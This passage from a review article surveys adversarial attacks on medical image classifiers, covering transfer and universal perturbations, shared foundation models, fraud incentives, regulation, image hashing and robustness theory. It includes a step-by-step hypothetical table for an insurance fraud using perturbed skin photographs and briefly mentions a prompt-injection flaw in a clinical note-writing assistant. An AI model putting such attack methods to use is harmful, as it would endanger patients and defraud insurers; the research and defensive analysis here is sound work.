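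Rodriguez and colleagues advise developers who can't defend a model to choose the smallest one that performs well enough. The evidence for size itself is weaker than this suggests. Among the ResNets, those with 32 and 50 layers were no easier to attack than the one with 20, except on chest X-rays. And the five-layer network is shallow but not small. Its filters cover 7 × 7 pixels, and their number doubles from 32 at each layer, so for colour images it has about

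$$49 \times (3 \cdot 32 + 32 \cdot 64 + 64 \cdot 128 + 128 \cdot 256 + 256 \cdot 512) \approx 8.5 \text{ million}$$

weights. In their original versions, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 have fewer than half a million. If Rodriguez and colleagues used those versions, a network with far more weights was the more robust one. Its low depth, wide filters or lack of skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer, may matter more than its size.

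Their saliency maps are also relevant to the texture argument. For the same medical images, the five-layer network's sensitive regions clustered on the relevant anatomy, while ResNet-50's were scattered. If this holds beyond the few examples shown, the scatter depends on the network as well as the tissue.

After adversarial training, the ranking depended on the task. ResNet-8 was the most robust ResNet on chest X-rays, with 82.1% accuracy under attack compared with 61.1% for ResNet-50. On OCT scans, ResNet-50 came first with 68.0%, and ResNet-8 came last with 47.3%. Rodriguez and colleagues did not include the five-layer network in this test. The advice to choose a small network therefore applies, at most, to models with ordinary training.

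### What makes an attack transfer

All of these attacks assume that the attacker has the model. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) studied attackers who have only a surrogate model and can't query the target. They used Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks for three tasks: identifying diabetic eye disease in 88,702 retinal photographs, 14 kinds of finding in 112,120 chest X-rays, and the spread of breast cancer in 327,680 small images of lymph-node tissue.

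They set the budget at about 2.5 grey levels, the largest change they tried that still looked subtle to them in all three kinds of image. As a control, they randomly shuffled the pixel changes within each perturbation. The shuffled perturbations left AUROC almost unchanged at that budget, so the damage came from the pattern of the changes, not their size.

They first studied pre-training, which means starting from a network already trained on ImageNet photographs instead of from random weights. The table gives the target's AUROC, averaged over the two networks and the two attacks (one-step and PGD).

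| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pre-trained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, random-start target | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| **Same architecture** | | | |
| Both pre-trained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both random-start | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Pre-trained target, random-start surrogate | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Random-start target, pre-trained surrogate | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
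| **Different architectures** | | | |
| Both pre-trained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Both random-start | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Pre-trained target, random-start surrogate | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Random-start target, pre-trained surrogate | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On retinal images, shared pre-training made an already harmful attack completely successful. It also strengthened the attack on chest X-rays, but weakened it on lymph-node images. Attack transfer rose most where pre-training had improved standard AUROC most (by 0.08 on retinal images, 0.03 on chest X-rays and not at all on lymph-node images), although three tasks are too few to establish this pattern. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that a network that benefits more from pre-training also keeps more of what it learned from ImageNet, which makes it more like other pre-trained networks.

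Similarity between target and surrogate seems to matter more than any fragility caused by pre-training. A pre-trained retinal model kept an AUROC of 0.80 when the surrogate had started from random weights, while a random-start target fell to 0.44 under the same kind of attack. Pre-trained networks with the same architecture start from identical weights, but that can't fully explain why attacks transfer between them, because shared pre-training also helped attacks transfer between different architectures.

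The second question was whether the attacker needs the target's training data. Bortsova and colleagues split each development set in half by patient and trained the target on one half. They trained surrogates on the same half, on the other half, or on 50% of the other half. All the networks started from random weights.

| Surrogate | Retina | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
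| Same architecture, other data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same architecture, half as much other data | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different architecture, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, other data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different architecture, half as much other data | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

When the surrogate and target had the same architecture, training the surrogate on different data from the same public collection weakened the attack on every task. A hospital's private images would probably differ more, so attacks could transfer even less well to a model trained on them. In earlier tests on medical models, including those by Finlayson and colleagues, the surrogate was trained on the target's own training data, so these tests may have overstated the threat to models trained on private images.

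Private data did not protect a pre-trained retinal model, however. In a final test, the target had only a tenth of its usual training data, and the surrogate was trained on the other half of the collection. When both models were pre-trained, the retinal target's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.13, or to 0.45 if their architectures differed. The AUROC of targets trained from random initialisation barely changed, but the retinal one started at only 0.61 and so had little performance to lose. The pre-trained case is the realistic one, since a hospital with few images has the most reason to start from a public network.

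Bortsova and colleagues also question Ma and colleagues' conclusion that medical systems are easy to attack. In Bortsova and colleagues' black-box tests, perturbations became visible before they reached full strength. Perturbations with the same size limit were also easier to see on chest X-rays than on the other images, so comparing by that limit alone can mislead.

### One perturbation for many images

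An attack takes less computation if one universal perturbation works on many images. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested such perturbations on seven pre-trained architectures, using skin photographs, OCT scans and chest X-rays. Their algorithm starts with a perturbation of zero, goes through the training images in random order, adds a small gradient-sign step computed on each, and keeps the total perturbation within a limit.

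With a limit of about 10 grey levels, the perturbation changed the prediction for 83% to 90% of skin images and 49% to 80% of chest X-rays. With a limit of about 15 levels, it changed the prediction for 72% to 75% of OCT scans. Random perturbations of the same size changed at most about 15% of predictions. These limits are ten or more times as large as the single grey level that Ma and colleagues needed when they computed a new perturbation for each image. Hirano and colleagues still describe the changes as almost imperceptible.

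Some of these rates are close to what a model would score if it gave every scan the same label. The OCT test set had four equally common classes, so such a model would change its answer on about 75% of scans, and most OCT scans did end up in one category. With two equally common classes the figure is 50%, and the two VGG networks, an older design, scored almost exactly that on chest X-rays. A model that gives nearly everyone the same diagnosis is useless, although Hirano and colleagues call these networks relatively robust. The failure would also be easy to notice if the attacker altered every scan.

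An attacker could use a targeted perturbation to make the seven networks classify 95% to 98% of chest X-rays as "normal", compared with about half without an attack.

Universal perturbations transferred poorly between architectures. Those computed on Inception-v3 changed about 45% of other networks' predictions on skin images, but only 10% on chest X-rays and 2% on OCT scans. Targeted perturbations did no better on other networks than no perturbation. An attacker would therefore need a close copy of the target model.

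An attacker may not need medical images. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) used 100,000 everyday photographs to compute perturbations for the same kind of medical classifier. Against pre-trained Inception-v3, these changed about 80% of skin predictions and 50% of chest predictions. With a perturbation aimed at the "normal" class, three architectures classified 96% to 100% of chest X-rays as normal.

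Networks trained from random weights resisted these photograph-based perturbations better on two of the three tasks, even when the perturbations were twice as large. The photograph-based perturbations changed 50% of skin predictions and 22% of chest predictions, compared with 93% and 46% for perturbations computed from medical images. On OCT scans, both kinds changed about 75% of predictions. Features left over from pre-training therefore probably explain only part of the weakness.

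### Should developers keep their designs private?

Bortsova and colleagues advise developers of security-critical systems not to publish the architecture, the starting weights or the names of public datasets they used. They also suggest replacing standard components where this does not reduce accuracy much. They want test methods and test data to stay public, and recommend secrecy only in addition to explicit defences.

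Their experiments partly support the advice, since an attacker who guesses the pre-training or the data wrongly usually does less damage. But there are few popular networks, and an attacker can try them all. Hirano and colleagues add that an attacker can estimate a perturbation from the model's outputs alone, and NIST's figure of fewer than 1,000 queries suggests that this can take little effort. Bortsova and colleagues didn't test attacks that query the model, so their results can't show how much secrecy helps against such attacks.

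Keeping models secret also has drawbacks. Hirano and colleagues point out that medical images are scarce, so institutions need to collaborate, and closed models would slow collaboration. Finlayson and colleagues expect most architectures to become public anyway, because peer review and approval require transparency. Giving up pre-training would be worse for patients in some cases. In Bortsova and colleagues' retinal task, doing so lowered AUROC from 0.94 to 0.86 with plentiful data, and from 0.88 to 0.61 with little.

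Hospitals already keep training images private to protect patients, but Minagi and colleagues' attack shows that this is not enough to secure a model whose weights are public. Hiding the weights makes attacks harder, though a hospital should still assume that an attacker may obtain or approximate them.

### Ambiguous diagnoses, standard images and shared architectures

Finlayson and colleagues give technical reasons to expect medicine to be especially exposed to adversarial attacks. Three of these could make the classifiers themselves easier to mislead: ambiguous diagnoses, standardised images and shared architectures. They did not test any of the three separately.

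Some researchers argue that because specialists often disagree about the correct diagnosis, an attacker could choose borderline images, and even an expert review would then struggle to show that anything was wrong. This is a good argument that such attacks would be hard to detect, but it doesn't show that the classifier is easier to mislead. A borderline image may need a smaller perturbation if the model is also unsure about it, and Konz and Mazurowski's work on label sharpness points in a similar direction. Ambiguity can't be necessary, though, since PGD reversed the classification of practically every image in the tests, including clear ones. Measuring whether images on which doctors disagree need smaller perturbations would show how much ambiguity adds to the vulnerability.

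Finlayson and colleagues also suggest that standardised image capture makes medical models easier to attack, which is plausible but untested. Radiographers position patients in set ways and use set exposures, so a perturbation does not have to keep working when the angle and lighting change, as it would on a road sign seen from a car. However, an attacker who edits a stored photograph of a cat has the same advantage. Standardisation might help universal perturbations more, because the same anatomy falls on roughly the same pixels each time. Hirano and colleagues' results do not clearly show this. Skin photographs, which vary more in framing than chest X-rays, had the highest rates of changed predictions, though they also had more classes to move between.

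Their third reason, the small number of shared architectures, now has experimental support from Bortsova and colleagues, who found that shared pre-training also matters. On retinal images, attacks transferred better between two different architectures with the same pre-training (AUROC 0.24, where lower means a stronger attack) than between two randomly initialised copies of one architecture (0.44). On chest X-rays, attacks transferred about equally well in both cases, and on lymph-node images, sharing an architecture mattered much more. Attacks can therefore transfer through shared learned features as well as shared design, and which matters more depends on the task.

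### Foundation models shared by many hospitals

A foundation model is a large network that one organisation trains on broad data and others adapt to their own tasks. A hospital may leave the network unchanged and train only a small classifier on its output. If several hospitals do this with the same network, their models share an architecture and most of their weights, so an attacker who downloads the network has an almost perfect surrogate for all of them.

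*Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* describes attacks on a fixed pathology model followed by a simple classifier. A perturbation computed for one tissue type cut accuracy for that type from 97.37% to 1.42% on the images used to compute it, and to 29.80% on new ones. A single perturbation for all tissue types apparently cut accuracy to 14.10% on the images used and 12.27% on new ones, so its effect did not depend on whether an image had been used to compute it.

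The method for making tissue-specific perturbations uses the output of the whole system, including the final classifier, which a hospital would normally keep private. Success on new images therefore does not directly show that one perturbation would work against many hospitals' classifiers. Bortsova and colleagues' results make this likely for some tasks, because shared pre-training helped attacks even after developers had retrained the networks. But given the lymph-node exception, it may not hold for pathology.

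How a hospital adapts the model may also matter. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that, under artefacts such as blur and noise, segmentation models adapted by changing only a small set of added weights lost nearly twice as much accuracy as fully retrained ones. It did not test deliberate attacks. A direct test would train separate classifiers on one shared model with data from several hospitals, compute a perturbation without access to any of those classifiers, and count how many it misleads.

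## Incentives, access and the record from clinical practice

In every experiment described so far, the attackers were researchers. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a Policy Forum article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argued that the other people who might have a reason to attack a medical model are mainly those who commit or tolerate insurance fraud. As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public report of anyone using an adversarial example against an image or ECG classifier in clinical use. But few hospitals or manufacturers seem to look for such attacks, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none has happened.

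### Who would gain from a changed diagnosis

US insurers often base payments on the codes that doctors record for diagnoses and treatments. Some doctors and hospitals "upcode", which means choosing the codes that bring the highest payment. In the 2018 preprint that reported their attack experiment, Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. They expect insurers to start requiring an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses before paying.

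A doctor paid per procedure would then profit from getting the algorithm to classify healthy patients as ill. An insurer required to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier found diabetic retinopathy might instead add noise to mildly positive photographs, so that it paid for fewer operations. Drug companies would have a motive too, because researchers often judge a cancer drug by the size of tumours on CT scans. If a regulator let a classifier measure the tumours, the company running the trial could alter the scans. The preprint cites a median revenue of up to $1.67 billion per cancer drug within four years of approval.

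Medical billing is the precedent for adversarial attacks on medical classifiers. Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, explains that insurers already used machine learning for first decisions on claims. Doctors and hospitals tried combinations of codes until one brought approval or a higher payment, without committing overt fraud. Hospitals spent up to $99,000 per physician a year on billing. Finlayson argues that trying out codes already counts as an adversarial attack under a broad definition that covers any input crafted to influence a model. It does not fit the narrower definition of a tiny change that leaves the true diagnosis the same. The precedent is good evidence of motive, but it does not show that anyone who adjusts codes would also alter pixels.

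In 2019, Finlayson himself thought attacks on images were not very realistic, because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers to approve anything. He also ranked adversarial attacks far below other problems with medical machine learning, such as differences between the training data and the patients a model is later used on.

The preprint adds that weaknesses in hospital software can last for years. The World Health Organization published the tenth edition of its disease codes in 1990, but in 2013 most US hospitals still used the ninth, from 1978. Switching cost large centres up to $20 million each. Auditing is also hard. Five companies supplied about half the market for electronic records, hundreds supplied the rest, and they had no shared method for checking that a message had arrived unaltered. Hospitals also customise their systems in ways that outside auditors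 struggle to follow.

The comparison with disease codes probably overstates how hard it is to fix one classifier, because a manufacturer can replace a model without changing the hospital's billing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a 2022 law also lets manufacturers agree some future changes with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance. Manufacturers would still need a more robust model to install.

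### One fraud, step by step

The preprint's most detailed example concerns skin surgery. An insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier confirms from a close-up photograph that surgery is necessary, and a dishonest dermatologist wants to be paid for removing harmless moles. In a real case that did not involve machine learning, a Florida dermatologist went to prison for 22 years after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. The table lists what the hypothetical fraud would require.

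| Step | What the dermatologist does | What the dermatologist must control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Photographs a real patient's borderline mole | The camera and the choice of patient |
| 2 | Intercepts the file before the insurer receives it | The image between capture and submission |
| 3 | Computes a perturbation that makes the classifier report melanoma | The insurer's model, a good surrogate, or enough queries to the model |
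| 4 | Saves and sends the altered photograph | The file format, so that rounding, resizing or compression does not remove the perturbation |
| 5 | Passes the insurer's identity check | Nothing more, because the patient's own features are still in the image |
| 6 | Receives approval and operates | Whether anyone at the insurer reads the photograph independently, or a mole ambiguous enough to survive such a reading |
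| 7 | Survives a later audit | Any stored copy of the original photograph, and the laboratory's report on the removed tissue |

The first two steps are easy for a dermatologist, who owns the camera and sends the file. An outside hacker would have to break into a network to complete them.

Step 3 is harder. Finlayson and colleagues' attack on skin images often failed when they computed it on a surrogate model, so an attacker without the insurer's model should expect the same. The risk in step 7 grows with time. Dermatologists often remove suspicious moles that turn out to be benign, so one such result would prove little. Hundreds of benign moles that the classifier had labelled malignant with near certainty would be much harder to explain, if the insurer compared the classifier's output with the laboratory results.

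The dermatologist could also commit simpler frauds, such as submitting a photograph of someone else's melanoma. The insurer might catch this by comparing the image with earlier ones because, according to the preprint, skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often as distinctive as fingerprints. The dermatologist could instead take a dozen genuine photographs and send the one most likely to get approval. Finlayson expects many doctors to be more comfortable with this, or with rotating and rescaling an image, than with sending an outright fake. Choosing among real photographs seems the most likely form of manipulation, because it needs no gradients and leaves no altered file to find.

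### Attack or workaround?

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, replied that some manipulation of this kind corrects errors. In the notation used earlier, where $h(x)$ is the model's answer and $y$ the true diagnosis, the difference is

$$\text{attack: } h(x) = y,\; h(x') \ne y \qquad\qquad \text{workaround: } h(x) \ne y,\; h(x') = y.$$

Unlike an attacker, someone using a workaround changes an input that the model gets wrong. Slee's example comes from the legal scholar Jennifer Raso, who studied welfare caseworkers in Ontario after an automated system took over benefit decisions. The caseworkers learned to enter a client's data in ways that produced the decision they thought the law and the client's needs required. A doctor whose patient has been wrongly refused treatment has the same motive to change the input.

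Researchers can tell an attack from a workaround in a laboratory, where the label $y$ is known, but in a clinic nobody may know whether a borderline mole is dangerous, and then the two look identical. Slee therefore objects that the *Science* article adopts the insurer's point of view. The article mentions that insurers want to pay less, but treats doctors and hospitals as the likely attackers and says little about manipulation by insurers.

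Slee is right about single cases, but over many cases the difference becomes visible, because laboratory results and later illness show whether the patients needed the treatment. Workarounds also work better with codes than with pixels. A doctor who adds computed noise to a photograph leaves a misleading image in the patient's record, where it could later cause another model to make an error.

### No confirmed attack on a clinical classifier

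Carne reported in *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable to attack* that, in 2019, the researchers writing in *Science* knew of no cutting-edge adversarial attack in healthcare. That still appears to be the case for image and ECG classifiers, apart from one unconfirmed claim.

That claim comes from AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026), an unsigned article about an unnamed National Health Service trust in the east of England. It describes an intruder who added one faint pattern, of at most 4/255, to between 340 and 400 chest X-rays over six weeks so that screening software would miss disease. The article names neither the software nor any document that would confirm the story, and no other outlet seems to have reported it. It is also odd that the pattern supposedly produced confident negative results, yet the software's vendor supposedly noticed the attack because the scores had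 drifted towards the middle of the range. Without confirmation from the trust or a regulator, the story should not count as evidence.

Researchers have found weaknesses in other kinds of clinical AI. The security company HiddenLayer (2026) describes serious flaws in an assistant that was writing up medical appointments for more than two million patients a week. One flaw allowed prompt injection, in which hidden text gives instructions to a language model. But a research team discovered these flaws, and the assistant writes notes rather than classifying scans.

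Ordinary cyberattacks on hospitals are well documented. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) describes radiology departments as particularly vulnerable. Ransomware locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays, so the attacker wants the hospital to notice. Yesil's *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (2026) reports the recall of a widely used program for storing medical images because of a security flaw. Security researchers have also found hospital image servers that anyone on the internet could open without a password.

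In 2019, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used an image generator to add and remove lung tumours in CT scans, and the forgeries misled radiologists. With a hospital's permission, they also planted a small device on its network and intercepted scans. However, the forgeries change the correct reading of a scan, so they are not adversarial examples.

All of these cases concern access. They make step 2 of the skin fraud plausible even for an outsider, but none shows that anyone has computed a perturbation and used it. A criminal who has reached a hospital's image archive can probably make money faster by locking it and demanding a ransom.

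### How much the lack of reports shows

The answer depends on how likely an attack is to come to light. Suppose that there had been $n$ attacks and that each had an independent probability $d$ of being discovered and made public. The chance of no report at all would be

$$(1-d)^n.$$

With 100 attacks and a 10% chance of discovering each one, the probability of no reports is about 1 in 38,000, so the lack of reports would be strong evidence against that many attacks. With a 1% chance of discovery, the probability is 37%, and the lack of reports would be very weak evidence. Both discovery rates are only illustrations, since nobody has measured $d$.

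$d$ may be low because the perturbation is nearly invisible, and a radiologist who notices a wrong answer from the software will probably put it down to ordinary error. A successful fraud also harms no one who would complain. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, but a report of a missed finding might not show that someone altered the image.

Routine monitoring may miss adversarial attacks. The Congressional Research Service counts about 1,450 AI-enabled devices that the FDA has authorised, most of them through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA says it generally does not require 510(k) applications to include a plan for monitoring performance after release. Some manufacturers monitor their devices anyway, and a sudden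 change in scores could expose a clumsy attack, but a few altered images a week would be much harder to detect.

The lack of reported attacks is therefore better evidence against large, disruptive attacks than against quiet fraud. Easier alternatives exist, and few people have both the motive and the skill, which is separate evidence that attacks are rare. Finlayson compares deliberately harming patients with hacking pacemakers, which researchers had known how to do for more than a decade, though few people seemed inclined to try.

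Counting entries in incident databases can also overstate the number of attacks. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake X-Rays Deceive Radiologists and AI Systems* (2026) is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, but it records the study of synthetic X-rays by Tordjman's team, not an attack on a hospital.

### What US and EU regulators ask for

In its 2025 draft, the FDA warns under "model evasion" that attackers could modify inputs to make a model misclassify them. It suggests that manufacturers consider adversarial training and strict input checks, and that they explain how they manage any loss of accuracy that adversarial training causes. It also says that test data should generally come from different sites than the development data. A manufacturer that followed both recommendations would have to measure how adversarial training affects accuracy at new hospitals.

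The draft's minimum security tests are poorly suited to revealing vulnerability to adversarial examples. They are fuzz testing, which feeds software malformed inputs to see whether it fails, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. A classifier could pass both and still misread every image under PGD, because random or broken inputs rarely resemble a computed perturbation. Checking that an image "conforms to expected patterns" may not help much either, since an adversarial X-ray has the right size, format and anatomy. The draft also sets no required accuracy under attack.

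The guidance also has no legal force. It appears still to be a draft, and the FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for lower priorities. In February 2026 the FDA issued a separate final guidance document, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which replaced a version from June 2025. This document also contains recommendations, but it covers section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is binding. That section requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack to have processes that give reasonable assurance of security. They must also submit a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after release.

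The text of the EU's AI Act goes further. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. It refers to resilience against "unauthorised third parties", a term that fits a hacker better than a dermatologist who is entitled to submit the photographs.

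Article 15 does not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start date for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Under the original Act, all rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's legal alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that the Council and the Parliament rejected a European Commission proposal to take medical devices out of most of the Act.

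Older systems get a further exemption. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the start date can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For systems sold to other buyers, the exemption could discourage manufacturers from retraining a classifier to resist attack, because retraining might count as a significant change.

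Whether regulators should demand robustness now is disputed. By Slee's account, Finlayson and colleagues advised in *Science* against enforcing such demands too early, for fear of stifling innovation. They also wanted regulatory reviews to assess resistance to attack. Slee calls the delay in enforcement procrastination. He argues that if hospitals buy these systems before anyone has worked out the cost of governing them, the systems will seem cheaper than doctors even though they may not be.

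### Hashing an image at capture

The 2018 preprint recommends protecting the image as well as the model. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string (64 characters in SHA-256, a common standard). Changing one pixel by one grey level produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The scanner or camera would compute the hash $H(x)$ as soon as it records image $x$, and send the hash to a store that the clinic and the insurer cannot edit. Before a classifier reads a submitted image $x'$, the recipient would compute $H(x')$ and compare it with $H(x)$. If they differ, the file has changed since capture.

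This check works however small the perturbation is, and it requires no knowledge of the attack. It doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy, whereas adversarial training may. Auditors could also use stored hashes to test old images for tampering, which would provide some of the missing evidence about how often attacks happen.

Compressing, cropping or converting an image for legitimate reasons also changes its hash, so the recipient needs the original file and must do the processing itself. Finlayson and colleagues suggest having a third party process and analyse the raw images. They compare this to the federal rules on how US laboratories handle clinical samples, but admit that standardising the whole healthcare system in this way would be an immense task.

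Hashing also cannot detect changes made before capture. An eye doctor could attach an adversarial patch to the camera lens, and the resulting photograph would still pass the hash check. Hashing would also miss interference with an ECG signal before the device records it, or a dermatologist picking the most useful of a dozen real photographs.

Slee objects that hashing would block workarounds along with attacks, and would reduce doctors to supervised data-entry technicians. This seems too strong for hashing alone, since doctors could still choose which image to send, write notes and appeal against a refusal. The danger is greater where an insurer treats the classifier's answer as final, but a right to have a doctor review the refusal would address that more directly than leaving image files open to alteration.

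## What mathematical models say about the trade-off

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, could lower a classifier's standard accuracy, its accuracy at a new hospital, or both. Standard accuracy falls if, to resist attack, the model must give up faint patterns that predict the disease. Accuracy at a new hospital can rise or fall, depending on whether the remaining patterns still predict the disease there. Mathematical models make both arguments precise, but they describe data much simpler than a scan, and nearly all the accompanying experiments used everyday photographs.

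### Useful patterns that a tiny change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers are easy to attack because they learn real patterns that people can't see. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an animal looks, scaled to an average of zero. If the label $y$ is +1 or −1, a feature is useful when

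$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\, f(x)\,] > 0,$$

that is, when it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust when it stays useful after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. Ordinary training does not select against such features, because they lower the loss as well as any others.

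To test whether non-robust features help, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph with a targeted attack so that a standard classifier gave it a wrong label, then stored the photograph under that label. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network on this set and tested the network on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
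|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, same wrong label for every member of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR10, so the perturbations must contain information that helps to classify normal photographs. The 43.7% from fixed wrong labels is the most convincing figure, because if every dog is labelled "cat", for example, a network that learned from visible shapes would get the test photographs wrong. With random wrong labels, the perturbations might include a little of what people can see, and Gabriel Goh found a small effect of this kind. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* reports a similar result for five kinds of medical image.

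Shared non-robust features would also explain why attacks transfer from one model to another. The architectures that learned most from the altered photographs were also misled most often by transferred attacks. But non-robust features can't fully explain adversarial examples, because Preetum Nakkiran has constructed some that exploit no useful feature.

The existence of useful non-robust features does not prove that robustness must reduce accuracy, since the robust features might be good enough on their own. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple case in which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile rule, while adversarial training produces a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one.

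### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a case where the cost is unavoidable. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

The strong feature equals the label most of the time. Each weak feature is mostly noise, but its average is shifted toward the label by a small amount $\eta$. Averaging many weak features cancels the noise, so together they can predict the label better than the strong feature can.

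An attacker with a budget of $2\eta$ can move every weak feature's average from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, where it would be for the opposite label. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, against such an attacker, a classifier whose standard error rate is at most $\kappa$ has an accuracy under attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\kappa.$$

To see why, suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time. After the attack, a diseased patient usually has a strong feature that indicates disease and weak features that look healthy. The same combination occurs naturally in the 5% of healthy people whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that is almost always right on unaltered cases has to call those people healthy, so it will call the attacked patient healthy too. The combination is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as common among attacked diseased patients as among healthy people, which gives the factor in the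 formula. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore get at most 19% right under attack.

This holds for every classifier, however much data it learns from, but not for every kind of data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, states only that there are distributions where a robust classifier has to ignore weak features and accept lower standard accuracy.

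An example with invented numbers shows how much standard accuracy a robust classifier can lose. Let the strong feature match the label 90% of the time, and let there be 100 weak features, each with an average of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the weak features then averages 0.3 times the label, with a standard deviation of 0.1. It has the wrong sign only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations, so a classifier that uses it is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.6 can shift that average to −0.3 times the label, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. The same attack can only shrink the strong feature from 1 to 0.4, which leaves its sign unchanged. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore stays at 90% under attack, but its standard accuracy is about ten points lower than that of the classifier that uses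 the weak features.

With a budget of 0.1, the weak features still give 97.7% accuracy under attack. The strong feature becomes the better choice only above a budget of about 0.17, so below that even a developer who cares only about attacks should keep the weak features.

### TRADES and the price on real photographs

A developer may want something between these extremes. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

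$$R_{\text{attack}} = R_{\text{standard}} + R_{\text{boundary}}.$$

The boundary error is the share of cases that the model classifies correctly but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary, where a perturbation can push them across. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part. In its usual form, the loss for one image is

$$-\ln p_y(x) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big),$$

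where $p(x)$ is the model's list of class probabilities and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards the right answer on the unaltered image. The second penalises any change in the answer under attack, whether or not the answer was right. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on stability.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, compared this method with ordinary and adversarial training. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of about 8/255 for CIFAR10 and 1.3/255 for Restricted ImageNet.

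| Training | CIFAR10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% / 0.0% | 93.5% / 7.9% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% / 43.5% | 90.3% / 82.3% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% / 43.7% | 92.3% / 79.9% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% / 48.6% | 88.9% / 82.1% |

Robust training lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by about nine points on CIFAR10 but only about one point on Restricted ImageNet with $\beta$ = 1. Part of the difference is probably due to the smaller perturbations allowed on Restricted ImageNet, which were close to the one grey level that was enough to fool Ma and colleagues' medical classifiers.

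Current methods still reduce standard accuracy. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) describe this loss as significant and propose a different remedy. They train one network on unaltered images and another on attacked images, average the two sets of weights during training, and periodically restart both networks from the average.

### Are the classes far enough apart?

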